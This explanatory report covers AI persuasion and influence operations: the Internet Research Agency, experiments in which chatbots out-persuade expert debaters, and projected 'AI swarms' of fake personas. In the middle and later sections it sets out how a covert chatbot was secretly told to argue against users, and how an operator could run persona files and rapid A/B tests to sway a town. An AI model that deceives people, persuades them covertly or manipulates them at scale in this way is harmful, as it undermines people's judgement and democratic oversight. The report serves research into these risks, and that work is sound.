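# AI bots, mass manipulation and the loss of human guidance at machine speed and scale

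## What it means for AI to outpace people in shaping opinion and making decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write posts, hold conversations and make decisions much faster than people can, and their operators can run as many copies as they can afford. This gap in throughput, the amount of text or number of decisions produced in a given time, raises two worries. Automated accounts might manipulate what large numbers of people believe, and people might lose the ability to guide their societies as they hand more of their decisions to AI.

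The old way of running fake accounts in bulk shows how wide that gap is. Marat Burkhard, a blogger from St Petersburg, spent two months at the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that paid people to post pro-Kremlin comments from fake accounts. He told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that his quota was 135 comments per 12-hour shift, or about one every five minutes, each at least 200 characters long. Managers checked what he wrote, tested the staff on ideology and fined anyone who came in a minute late. Lyudmila Savchuk, another former employee, recalled in an account for the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS) that the company needed a night shift, starting at 9 p.m., to keep going around the clock. Meduza (2017), summarising an investigation by the Russian outlet RBC, put the staff at 250 or more, with as many as 90 people on the US desk at its peak in 2016, earning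 $1,400 to $2,100 a month. Burkhard's own count of some 40 rooms of about 20 people implies a much larger staff. On Meduza's figures, wages for the US desk alone were $126,000 to $189,000 a month at its peak.

An AI account can work around the clock and write much faster than a person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI systems and champion debaters argued policy questions with members of the public by text. The debaters took about 95 seconds over an average reply of 54 words, while the AI systems answered in under a second with 294 words. At six characters a word, about fifteen of the AI replies contain as much text as Burkhard had to write in a whole day, and an operator can add accounts without hiring more people. AI accounts also leave no former employees to reveal how an operation works.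 Outsiders know about the quotas and the fines because Burkhard and others left and talked to reporters.

### How the two risks connect

Human guidance means people's ability, individually and together, to notice what a system does, judge it, and change or stop it in time. It is broader than the engineering concept of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Guidance can also come from voters, journalists and courts.

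Manipulation impairs people's judgment, while delegating work to AI removes occasions on which someone would have noticed a problem or intervened. The security technologist Bruce Schneier gives a small example in *How AI Will Change Democracy* (2024), on his blog Schneier on Security. In November 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. A councilman had asked it for a bill and submitted the result without telling anyone who wrote it, and the council passed it unchanged. The law may be a good one, but drafting ordinarily requires someone to decide what a rule should say. No person did so at that stage, and the councillors who voted didn't know this.

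Manipulating opinion with AI and leaving decisions to AI can each make the other's risks worse. Suppose a city lets AI decide who gets housing benefit. Residents who dislike the results can vote the council out, provided that they hear about the mistakes and can tell real complaints from invented ones. If a few hundred fake claimants praise the new system on the municipal forum, residents will misjudge it. If officials no longer read the individual decisions, they can't contradict the fake claimants either.

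There is also some evidence for a link in the other direction. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites early findings that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. People who have stopped checking a machine's decisions are presumably easier for a machine to mislead, though this is an inference. Human guidance can also erode without a manipulator, a process that researchers call gradual disempowerment.

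### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

Schneier argues that when AI takes over a human task, the task itself changes, and that it can change along four dimensions: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. He and Nathan Sanders describe these in *Where AI Provides Value* (2025). Speed means doing the same thing sooner, as when software sharpens video that a skilled retoucher could also sharpen, given enough time. Scale means doing in millions of places at once what a person does well in one. Their example is online advertising, where models decide thousands of times a second whether to pay for a slot. Scope means breadth. No one person matches a chatbot across all topics, languages and styles, though specialists may beat it at everything it does. Sophistication is the number of factors a system can weigh together, as in chess or in predicting how a protein folds. AI can have these advantages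 without being more accurate than a person, and often it only has to be adequate and cheap to replicate.

Differences of degree can turn into differences of kind. Schneier's standard example is high-frequency trading, in which computers that traded faster ended up doing a different sort of trading, with its own strategies and dangers.

For manipulation, scale matters most. A stranger with strong views on a forum is ordinary politics, but an operator who controls ten thousand such accounts changes the forum itself. Scope comes next. Burkhard told RFE/RL that there were separate Ukrainian and English departments, and that staff with foreign languages earned 65,000 rubles or more while he earned 45,000. A single language model can do the work of all those departments. Speed lets an account reply while the reader is still there. Sophistication probably matters less, at least in bulk commenting,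 where the text only has to be passable.

The loss of human guidance depends most on speed, with sophistication close behind. A common safeguard is a "human in the loop", a person who reviews and approves each action before it takes effect, but this works only as long as the person can keep up. To illustrate the problem of sophistication, Schneier imagines a law that defines reckless driving as whatever a neural network flags as reckless, after training on street-camera footage to recognise behaviour that tends to end in accidents. The network might well spot dangerous drivers better than the police do. But it could not explain its criteria, so drivers could not say what the law forbids and legislators could not argue that it forbids too much. Scale adds to the problem because there are more decisions than people can review.

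### Bots, language models and agents

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Training adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve these predictions. A model that predicts well enough can answer questions, translate, summarise and argue, but by itself it can only take in text and produce more text.

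Developers make an AI agent by giving a language model a goal and the means to act, such as a web browser or the password to an account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes an agent as an AI that plans, carries out multi-step tasks and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. A language model alone writes a comment about a tax when asked, while an agent told to make the tax unpopular could log in to an account, find threads about the tax, post comments, read the replies and try again.

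A bot is an account or agent run by software that posts, replies or acts without a person writing each message. Burkhard's fake accounts were not bots, because he typed every word. Older bots mostly copied and pasted text, so platforms could catch them by the similarity of their posts. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) expect language models to remove that giveaway. They use the term "AI swarm" for many AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories while pursuing one goal.

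### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons they can examine and reject, while manipulation changes beliefs or behaviour by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026) makes a similar distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats deception as one kind of manipulation.

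Burkhard's team, for example, had to respond to news that Vladimir Putin had gone to Christmas mass in a village church. A supporter who posts that the visit was admirable and says why is persuading, and readers can consider the reason and dismiss it. Burkhard's department instead worked in threes. One writer played the "villain" and called the visit a bid for popularity, a second answered him with a link, and a third joined in with a picture. A reader of the forum saw three strangers arguing, two of them on the president's side. Even if every sentence had been true, this would have been manipulation, because the reader's natural conclusion, that most people there seemed to approve, was based on a lie about who was speaking.

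Other cases are harder to classify, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence stops. Their glossary counts emotional appeals and appeals to authority as persuasion, which is a looser standard than requiring reasons. In an experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and secretly instructed it to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Users could inspect every argument but could not know that the chatbot had been told to take the other side. If honest persuasion requires open goals, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* holds, the chatbot's persuasion was not honest.

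Most of the numbers in this field come from surveys that record only how far opinion moved, which isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### How researchers measure a change of mind

Hackenburg and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, had them chat with a persuader, and asked again. Because answers can change between the two questions even without persuasion, a control group went through the same steps but chatted about something non-political. The effect is the difference between the groups' answers afterwards. People were assigned to conversations at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike on average. Ordinary people recruited online as persuaders shifted opinion by 4.7 percentage points compared with the neutral chat. Simon likens a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talking to the barman, and leaving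 lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine.

Surveys use different scales, so researchers often convert a shift into standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers normally vary:

effect = (average answer in the treated group − average answer in the control group) ÷ standard deviation of the answers

Velez and colleagues report one effect that is unusually large for political attitudes and one that is unusually small. One openly persuasive conversation about basic income moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale (0.36 standard deviations), while eight weeks with the covert chatbot moved them 0.05 points (0.034 standard deviations).

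They also translated the results into votes, counting support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes and everything else as a no. The open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. The covert campaign shifted it by 1, with a margin of uncertainty from −1.6 to 3.7, which includes no effect. The 21 is not comparable with the 4.7 from Hackenburg's experiments, because it measures the net share of people who changed sides, while Hackenburg's points measure distance along a scale.

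### What the 2016 operation achieved

The Internet Research Agency's campaign around the 2016 US presidential election is the natural baseline for comparison with AI-run campaigns, since people wrote its posts. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users repeatedly during the campaign and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds.

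The researchers estimate that 32 million American users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds over eight months. But 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and 10% for 98%. In the last month before the vote, the average user's feed held about 4 posts a day from the agency, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median user had none from the agency. Exposure was heaviest among people who called themselves strong Republicans, who needed little persuading to vote for Donald Trump.

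Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's views on eight election issues, their political ideology or how far apart they thought the candidates were. Because failing to find an effect doesn't show that it is small, they also tested for effects above 0.2 standard deviations and ruled them out on 17 of 18 outcomes. They estimated that exposure changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, with a range from −1.15 to 0.78. Schroeder and colleagues summarize these results as no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. This slightly overstates the turnout finding, because the study counted staying at home only as part of a broader measure that also included switching candidate or voting for a third party.

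The study also cannot establish cause, only associations, because nobody assigned exposure to the Russian posts at random. It covers only Twitter, not Facebook or the hacking of political opponents. The top of the range for the vote, 0.78 points, is about the size of Trump's margin in Wisconsin (0.77), although Hillary Clinton would have needed other states as well to win the election. Eady and colleagues add that a foreign campaign may also succeed by making a country argue about the campaign itself.

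How reassuring the 2016 operation's small effect is depends on its cause. Schroeder and colleagues attribute it to the limits of human labour, which was expensive and slow and allowed few chances to experiment and adjust. AI could ease all of these limits, but the exposure data support this explanation only in part. Just 1% of the agency's accounts produced 89% of its posts that appeared in the sample's feeds, and by election day at least three-quarters of exposures to foreign campaigns came from retweets. The agency already had plenty of accounts that reached almost nobody, but it lacked accounts whose posts people wanted to share. Producing more posts helps with that only if AI can also learn quickly which ones get shared.

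### Altman's forecast

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli (2026) revisited the post in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* Altman has turned out to be right about persuasion, at least in typed conversation, where Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded both champion debaters and professional canvassers. Whether that came "well before" general intelligence depends on how one defines general intelligence. As for the strange outcomes, Tadepalli looked for signs of mass persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and in known foreign influence operations, and found none that convinced him.

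Altman has since become more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, as he explained in an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. If a chatbot nudged its users' opinions without anyone having planned it, there would be no operator to catch, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

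## Why faster writing makes an AI more persuasive in conversation

In typed conversation, current AI systems change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. The best evidence on why comes from an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues. When AI systems had to write as briefly and as slowly as a person, they did no better than well-trained debaters.

### Earlier experiments

In 2025 it was still unclear whether AI persuaded better than people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no difference. The AI's advantage was 0.02 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.09. But their search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already outdated. In seven of the twelve,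 participants read a single finished text and could not reply. Writing speed can't matter in such a test, because the reader never sees how long the text took to write.

When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, topic and format together, AI's persuasiveness relative to humans was about half a standard deviation higher in conversations than in single texts. This estimate is shaky because the calculation has five explanatory terms and only twelve data points, and it also implies that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4.

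*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, reports a live debate experiment with 900 people. Each participant argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms, against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and political affiliation. With those details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, its lead could have been due to chance. Salvi and colleagues first concluded that the personal details had helped GPT-4, but they reported a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026). The corrected difference between GPT-4 with and without the details is not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

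Two larger studies followed in December 2025. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Trump supporters who talked to a pro-Harris AI moved towards her by almost four points out of 100, Smithsonian Magazine reported. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertising. In Canada and Poland, the shifts averaged about ten points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

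The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes a chatbot persuasive, using 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 British participants. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. Earlier that year, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one.

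The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, producing a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Reframing the argument around the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction, as did deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners hold long, sympathetic conversations with voters. Personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

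How a model was trained mattered more than its size. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably equally large, differed by 3.5 points, while using ten times more computing power in training would add only an estimated 1.6. The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one that the second model scored highest. This raised Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with a GPT-4o version from August 2024.

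Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, so the amount of information was a plausible cause. But these participants talked only to machines, so the experiments could not show whether a skilled person would have been as persuasive.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

In an earlier test, reported in *This House Debates AI*, the open model Llama 3.1 405B did about as well as experienced human debaters. It won 51.2% of its contests in 100 formal debates against 20 of them, as judged by independent raters. In 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models in four experiments, comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, publishing their planned analysis before collecting data so that they could not choose a flattering one afterwards.

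Three of the experiments used ten British policy proposals and measured the change in people's agreement with them, as described earlier. Nobody told participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and had instructions to lead with information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

The human persuaders included ordinary people from an online panel and the top tenth from a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 panel members. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy proposals by vote and did about eight hours of paid research on them. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Tournament winners, debaters and canvassers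 could all win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Each lead has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters is based on its average across all three experiments. The AI systems in the debaters' own experiment led them by 6.0 points.

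Even the best human persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9 in the same two experiments. The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was largest among people who initially disagreed. Humans who relied on stories, shared values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts, so their choice of style doesn't explain the gap.

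Coaching helped surprisingly little. The 43 returning debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, with a range from −0.5 to 2.5, so there may have been no real gain.

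In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for money, because agreeing with a policy costs nothing. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The charity suited the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and those who donated gave larger amounts.

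A pound received a few minutes ago is easy to give away, and the result may not apply to larger sums. The AI also had a strategy made for the task, explaining what a donation achieves. The experiment didn't slow the AI down, so we can't tell from the donations whether it won because of its speed.

### Slowing the AI down

In the experiment with the coached debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI's lead depended on its long, almost instant replies. They added a constrained AI with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, close to the averages of the uncoached debaters.

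The delay was easy to impose, because the software only had to hold each message back. Length was harder, since models told to write about 50 words often overshot or undershot. So the researchers reset the target every day, using the formula

new target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's own average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. If a model had averaged 61 words over the first half of its conversations and the goal was 51, its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) ÷ 0.5, or 41 words. The constrained AI ended up averaging 55 words and 92 seconds.

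The software then randomly assigned participants to the normal AI, the constrained AI or a coached debater. The normal AI beat the coached debaters by 4.1 points. The difference between the constrained AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6. The normal AI beat the constrained AI by 4.2 points.

The researchers assigned persuaders at random, so the limit itself must have caused the drop. But the limit made messages both shorter and slower. The AI never wrote long messages slowly or short ones instantly, so it is unclear how much each change contributed. The chat software also put the human persuaders at a disadvantage. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and persuaders could not type while they waited for an answer. In an ordinary chat, a debater who could paste in prepared paragraphs might close some of the gap.

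Writing speed also can't explain all of the AI's lead over less skilled people. The constrained AI matched the coached debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points, about twice the 4.7 that ordinary people managed. This comparison is rough because it spans two experiments, but it suggests that an AI would out-persuade an ordinary person even at that person's typing speed. The debates run by Salvi and colleagues also support this. GPT-4 was instructed to write only one or two sentences per stage, so it wrote less than its human opponents, yet it did at least as well.

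### When the reader becomes the bottleneck

Text can only persuade people who read it, so the AI's advantage from writing faster depends on how quickly people read. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, with most between 175 and 300.

Leaving out the time that the participant spends writing back, the flow of text is

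words received per minute = 60 × words in the message ÷ (seconds of waiting + seconds of reading)

A person who reads 238 words per minute waits 95 seconds for a debater's average reply of 54 words and reads it in 14 seconds. Over the full 109 seconds, that is 30 words per minute. The AI's average reply of 294 words takes 74 seconds to read after a wait of at most one second, or about 235 words per minute. The constrained AI provides 31 words per minute, almost the same as the debater.

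The normal AI thus delivers about eight times as much text per minute as a debater. The reader spends 87% of the time waiting for the debater to finish but hardly waits for the AI, so the reader's own speed limits the pace of the conversation. This happens when the writer produces text faster than the reader can read it, which for a 294-word message means writing it in less than 74 seconds. For a slow reader, at 175 words per minute, the threshold is 101 seconds.

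Since the AI is already far past that point, making it faster would save the reader at most one second in 75. Future systems may well be more persuasive, but the improvement will have to come from better text.

These figures assume that people read every word. They had time to, since the median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, and six AI replies of average length take about seven and a half minutes to read. They may still have skimmed, in which case they took in less than the calculation suggests, because comprehension falls as people read faster.

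Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply can think about the previous one and come up with objections. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that long, instant messages leave people less opportunity for this. The AI's speed might therefore make it more persuasive by giving people either more reasons or less time to think of objections.

### How more text might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that the AI gives people more reasons. They used an automated system to extract every checkable claim from a large sample of the conversations and look it up on the web. The normal AI made about 37 of these claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

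Participants' ratings fit this account. When the AI's pace was limited, its scores for strength of argument and for how much people felt they had learned each fell by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. Scores for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by only six or seven points, and the slowed AI seemed more human than the normal one. If the normal AI had persuaded people through warmth, we would expect the opposite pattern.

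The researchers then compared 13 conditions, human and AI, plotting the average number of claims in each, on a logarithmic scale, against its persuasive effect. A straight line through the points accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Because the scale is logarithmic, an increase from 10 claims to 20 is associated with about the same gain in persuasion as an increase from 20 to 40.

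Despite the high R², this is weaker evidence than the randomised limit on pace, because nobody assigned the number of claims at random. Persuaders who made more claims also differed in other ways, such as how much they wrote and how well they argued, and any of these differences could explain the result. The R² also comes from only thirteen averages, and a line nearly always fits averages better than individual results, because averaging hides the variation between conversations. The researchers did check some alternatives, and found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. Confident wording, which earlier work had suggested as a reason for AI's success, did not explain its lead, because the AI used fewer words of emphasis than the humans did.

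The number of claims probably explains an important part of an AI's persuasiveness, but the choice of what to claim must matter too. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, a rise of 54%, so they must have ended up at about 4.6. They still tied with a constrained AI that made 12. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, picking the highest-scoring of a dozen drafts made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, the added claims would explain about a third of a point of that gain.

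Even if it is the claims that persuade people, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. This last possibility is close to manipulation as defined earlier, because it bypasses the reader's judgement, and the 2026 data can't separate it from the others.

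Chatbots argue from information even when nobody asks them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations in which users brought five models everyday questions from Reddit, and compared the models' answers with popular human replies to the same questions. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' turns and 22.6% of the human replies. Humans more often appealed to negative emotions or described their own experience. Language models also played the users, so the study shows how chatbots write but did not test whether their answers change people's minds.

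### False claims and the hope of better-informed citizens

If information is what persuades people, a persuasive AI might leave them better informed, a possibility that Hackenburg and colleagues take seriously. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, and an AI that argues from evidence could improve on it.

This depends on the claims being true, and participants were very bad at judging whether they were. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well (R² = 0.75) than the total number of claims did (R² = 0.89).

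In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions. Such an AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, while the average AI in the study made 5.6, of which 16.0% were inaccurate. A person talking to the more persuasive AI would therefore hear about three times as many accurate claims (15.5 instead of 4.7) and about seven times as many inaccurate ones (6.6 instead of 0.9). They would have no reliable way to tell which were which.

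The falsehoods don't seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made inaccurate claims more often but did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks like a by-product of producing so many claims, and if so, developers could in principle reduce it without making their systems less persuasive. In 2026, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

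Even if everything the AIs said in these experiments had been accurate, they could still have thoroughly misled people by leaving things out, because each had a conclusion to argue for. Participants said they had learned a lot, but a test of what they knew about both sides might have shown otherwise. In the election study by Lin and colleagues, the inaccuracies were also unevenly divided between the candidates. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, in a commentary that Nature Asia quotes, warn that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models "know", even when the models are explicitly told to stay truthful.

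So people could come away better informed if the model is accurate and they also hear the other side. Whoever deploys the AI decides whether it is accurate, and often has no interest in people hearing the other side.

### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited their participants back. In the three policy experiments, 2,782 people rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a range from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up. For the donations, participants received another pound after about four and a half months. The researchers could not detect any extra giving by those who had talked to the AI, compared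 with those who had talked to a canvasser.

Studies with shorter follow-ups measured the effect while it was still fading. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original shift a month after talking to GPT-4o. In the election study by Lin and colleagues, roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

If the AI had won by leaving people no time to object, its effect should also have faded faster than that of the slower human persuaders, because opinions that people change without much thought tend to change back sooner. Instead, the AI kept 14% of its effect and the humans kept 5%. This evidence is thin, because with so little left to measure, the humans' true share could be anything from zero to about a quarter. It is better evidence that participants had not just been telling the researchers what they seemed to want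 to hear, since few people would keep that up for ten months.

An operator who wanted a lasting effect would presumably have to keep talking to the same people, who might not put up with it outside a paid survey. It is still uncertain whether repeated conversations have a cumulative effect. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues ran for eight weeks barely changed its users' views, but it argued its case only when the subject came up.

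## How one operator can run thousands of AI accounts, and what known campaigns have done

In the experiments on conversation, each AI talked to one survey participant at a time. An operator who wants to sway a whole country has to reach people who haven't agreed to take part, preferably through someone with no visible connection to the operator. Some researchers expect AI to make this possible by running thousands of fake personas and learning from how readers react to them. But in the campaigns that AI companies have exposed so far, operators mostly used AI for writing, translation and office work. When they reached a large audience, it was usually one that a radio station or news outlet already had.

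### From botnets to swarms

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared objectives while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt in real time to the reactions of people and platforms, need very little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

The operator of a copy-and-paste botnet writes a slogan, and hundreds of accounts post, like and repost it on a schedule so that the platform's ranking software counts the repetition as popularity. These accounts can't hold a conversation. An AI swarm's accounts would be harder to catch by their similarity, since they could post at different hours and in different slang, with photorealistic profile pictures.

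Schroeder and colleagues expect other advantages too. Software could map who talks to whom in a community and work out which beliefs matter there. The agents could adapt locally and only occasionally synchronise with a central system, so one person could run thousands of them. Because agents don't get tired and stay cheap to run, they could remain in a community for years, while a human team usually leaves after an election.

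### How a swarm would learn from its readers

Suppose an operator wants a coastal town to reject a wind farm. The software gives a language model a set of characters, each with a file recording who they are, what they have posted and whom they have talked to. The model reads a character's file before it writes, so a fisherman doesn't become a teacher a month later. All the characters oppose the wind farm, but they give different reasons. The fisherman worries about his catch, while a nurse complains about her electricity bill. After each round of posts, the software counts the replies, likes and shares. If people ignore the posts about fishing but argue about the bills, the characters write more about bills in the next round, each in their own voice.

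Marketers call the basic step an A/B test: show two versions of a message to similar groups and keep the one that does better. Schroeder and colleagues think that swarms may run millions of very small ones. A simple example, with made-up numbers, shows why that could help. Suppose that one draft in 200 is a hit, which 3 in 1,000 readers share, while 1 in 1,000 readers share an ordinary post. The chance of having written at least one hit after n drafts is

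chance = 1 − (199/200)ⁿ

and it passes 50% at 139 drafts. A human team that writes and tests 20 drafts a day gets there in a week. An AI system that manages 2,000 a day gets there in an hour and forty minutes.

But testing drafts also requires readers. Among 5,000 readers, an ordinary post gets about 5 shares and a hit about 15, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Among 500 readers, the expected counts fall to 0.5 and 1.5, and the operator learns very little. Testing 139 drafts properly takes about 700,000 views, whether a person or an AI writes them. The AI finishes a week ahead of the human team only if it can get those views in under two hours.

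Most fake accounts reach far fewer people. Posts by an Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2025 typically got 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. At 250 views each, it would take 2,800 posts to get 700,000 views. A thousand accounts could reach that total with about three posts each, provided the views came from people and not from other bots.

Even then, a hit post might not spread far. If 3 in 1,000 readers share it and each share brings 250 new views, each share leads to only 0.75 more on average, so the chain dies out. The operator still benefits, because the post reaches about four times its original audience, compared with one and a third times for an ordinary post.

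Sharing a post also doesn't mean believing it. Without a survey, the operator of a swarm would mostly have to judge posts by clicks and comments, and might end up with posts that annoy people without changing their beliefs.

### No clear evidence of autonomous swarms

Much of the *Science* article is a projection. In a later study of what such systems could do in Africa, Schroeder's team also checked how much of the projection had come true. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were conducting influence operations at scale. The components exist, and small models on ordinary computers can already write short political messages in character. Nobody has tested these models in a real-world coordinated campaign, and we can't estimate the cost of a whole campaign from the low cost of generating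 text.

The Africa study defines a swarm slightly differently. Its definition requires only some degree of autonomy and treats each property as a matter of degree, but it also requires the agents to act collectively, for instance by dividing up tasks and sharing information. This excludes a flood of AI-written posts, fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule, and a person who uses a chatbot to run several accounts.

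The researchers arrange AI-assisted campaigns on a ladder with four levels:

1. People use AI to write, translate, summarise or reword political messages.
2. Many accounts keep distinct identities and post coordinated material, but people still direct most of what they do.
3. AI agents change their messages or targets in response to reactions, and coordinate across accounts with less supervision.
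4. The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. The researchers regard this level as speculative.

Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people and AI to come before autonomous swarms. AI would supply volume, translation and draft personas, while people would supply judgement, local knowledge and accounts that others already trust. An influencer could pick one of twenty AI-written versions of a message, change a few words and post it under a real name. A detector that looks for fake people would not flag that account.

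The case studies of Mali and Ethiopia suggest that local people will remain useful to attackers. In Mali, the army, armed groups and foreign governments compete to explain the war, and journalists have trouble checking claims before they spread. In Ethiopia, the state is better able than Mali's to organise online supporters itself. In either country, a model may write grammatical sentences but miss how people there talk about politics, because its training data contain little text in many African languages. This weakness gives speakers of those languages only limited protection, because the software that moderates posts and detects coordination has the same gaps, and attackers can hire local people to make up for what the model misses.

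Small online communities may be easier to flood with fake accounts. A snapshot of Malian Twitter, which the researchers cite from their earlier work, contained 56,505 accounts. A thousand fake accounts would be almost 2% of a network that size. But only 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Most people there would hear a swarm's messages second-hand, if at all, from a radio host or neighbour who saw them online.

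### How companies rate a campaign's reach

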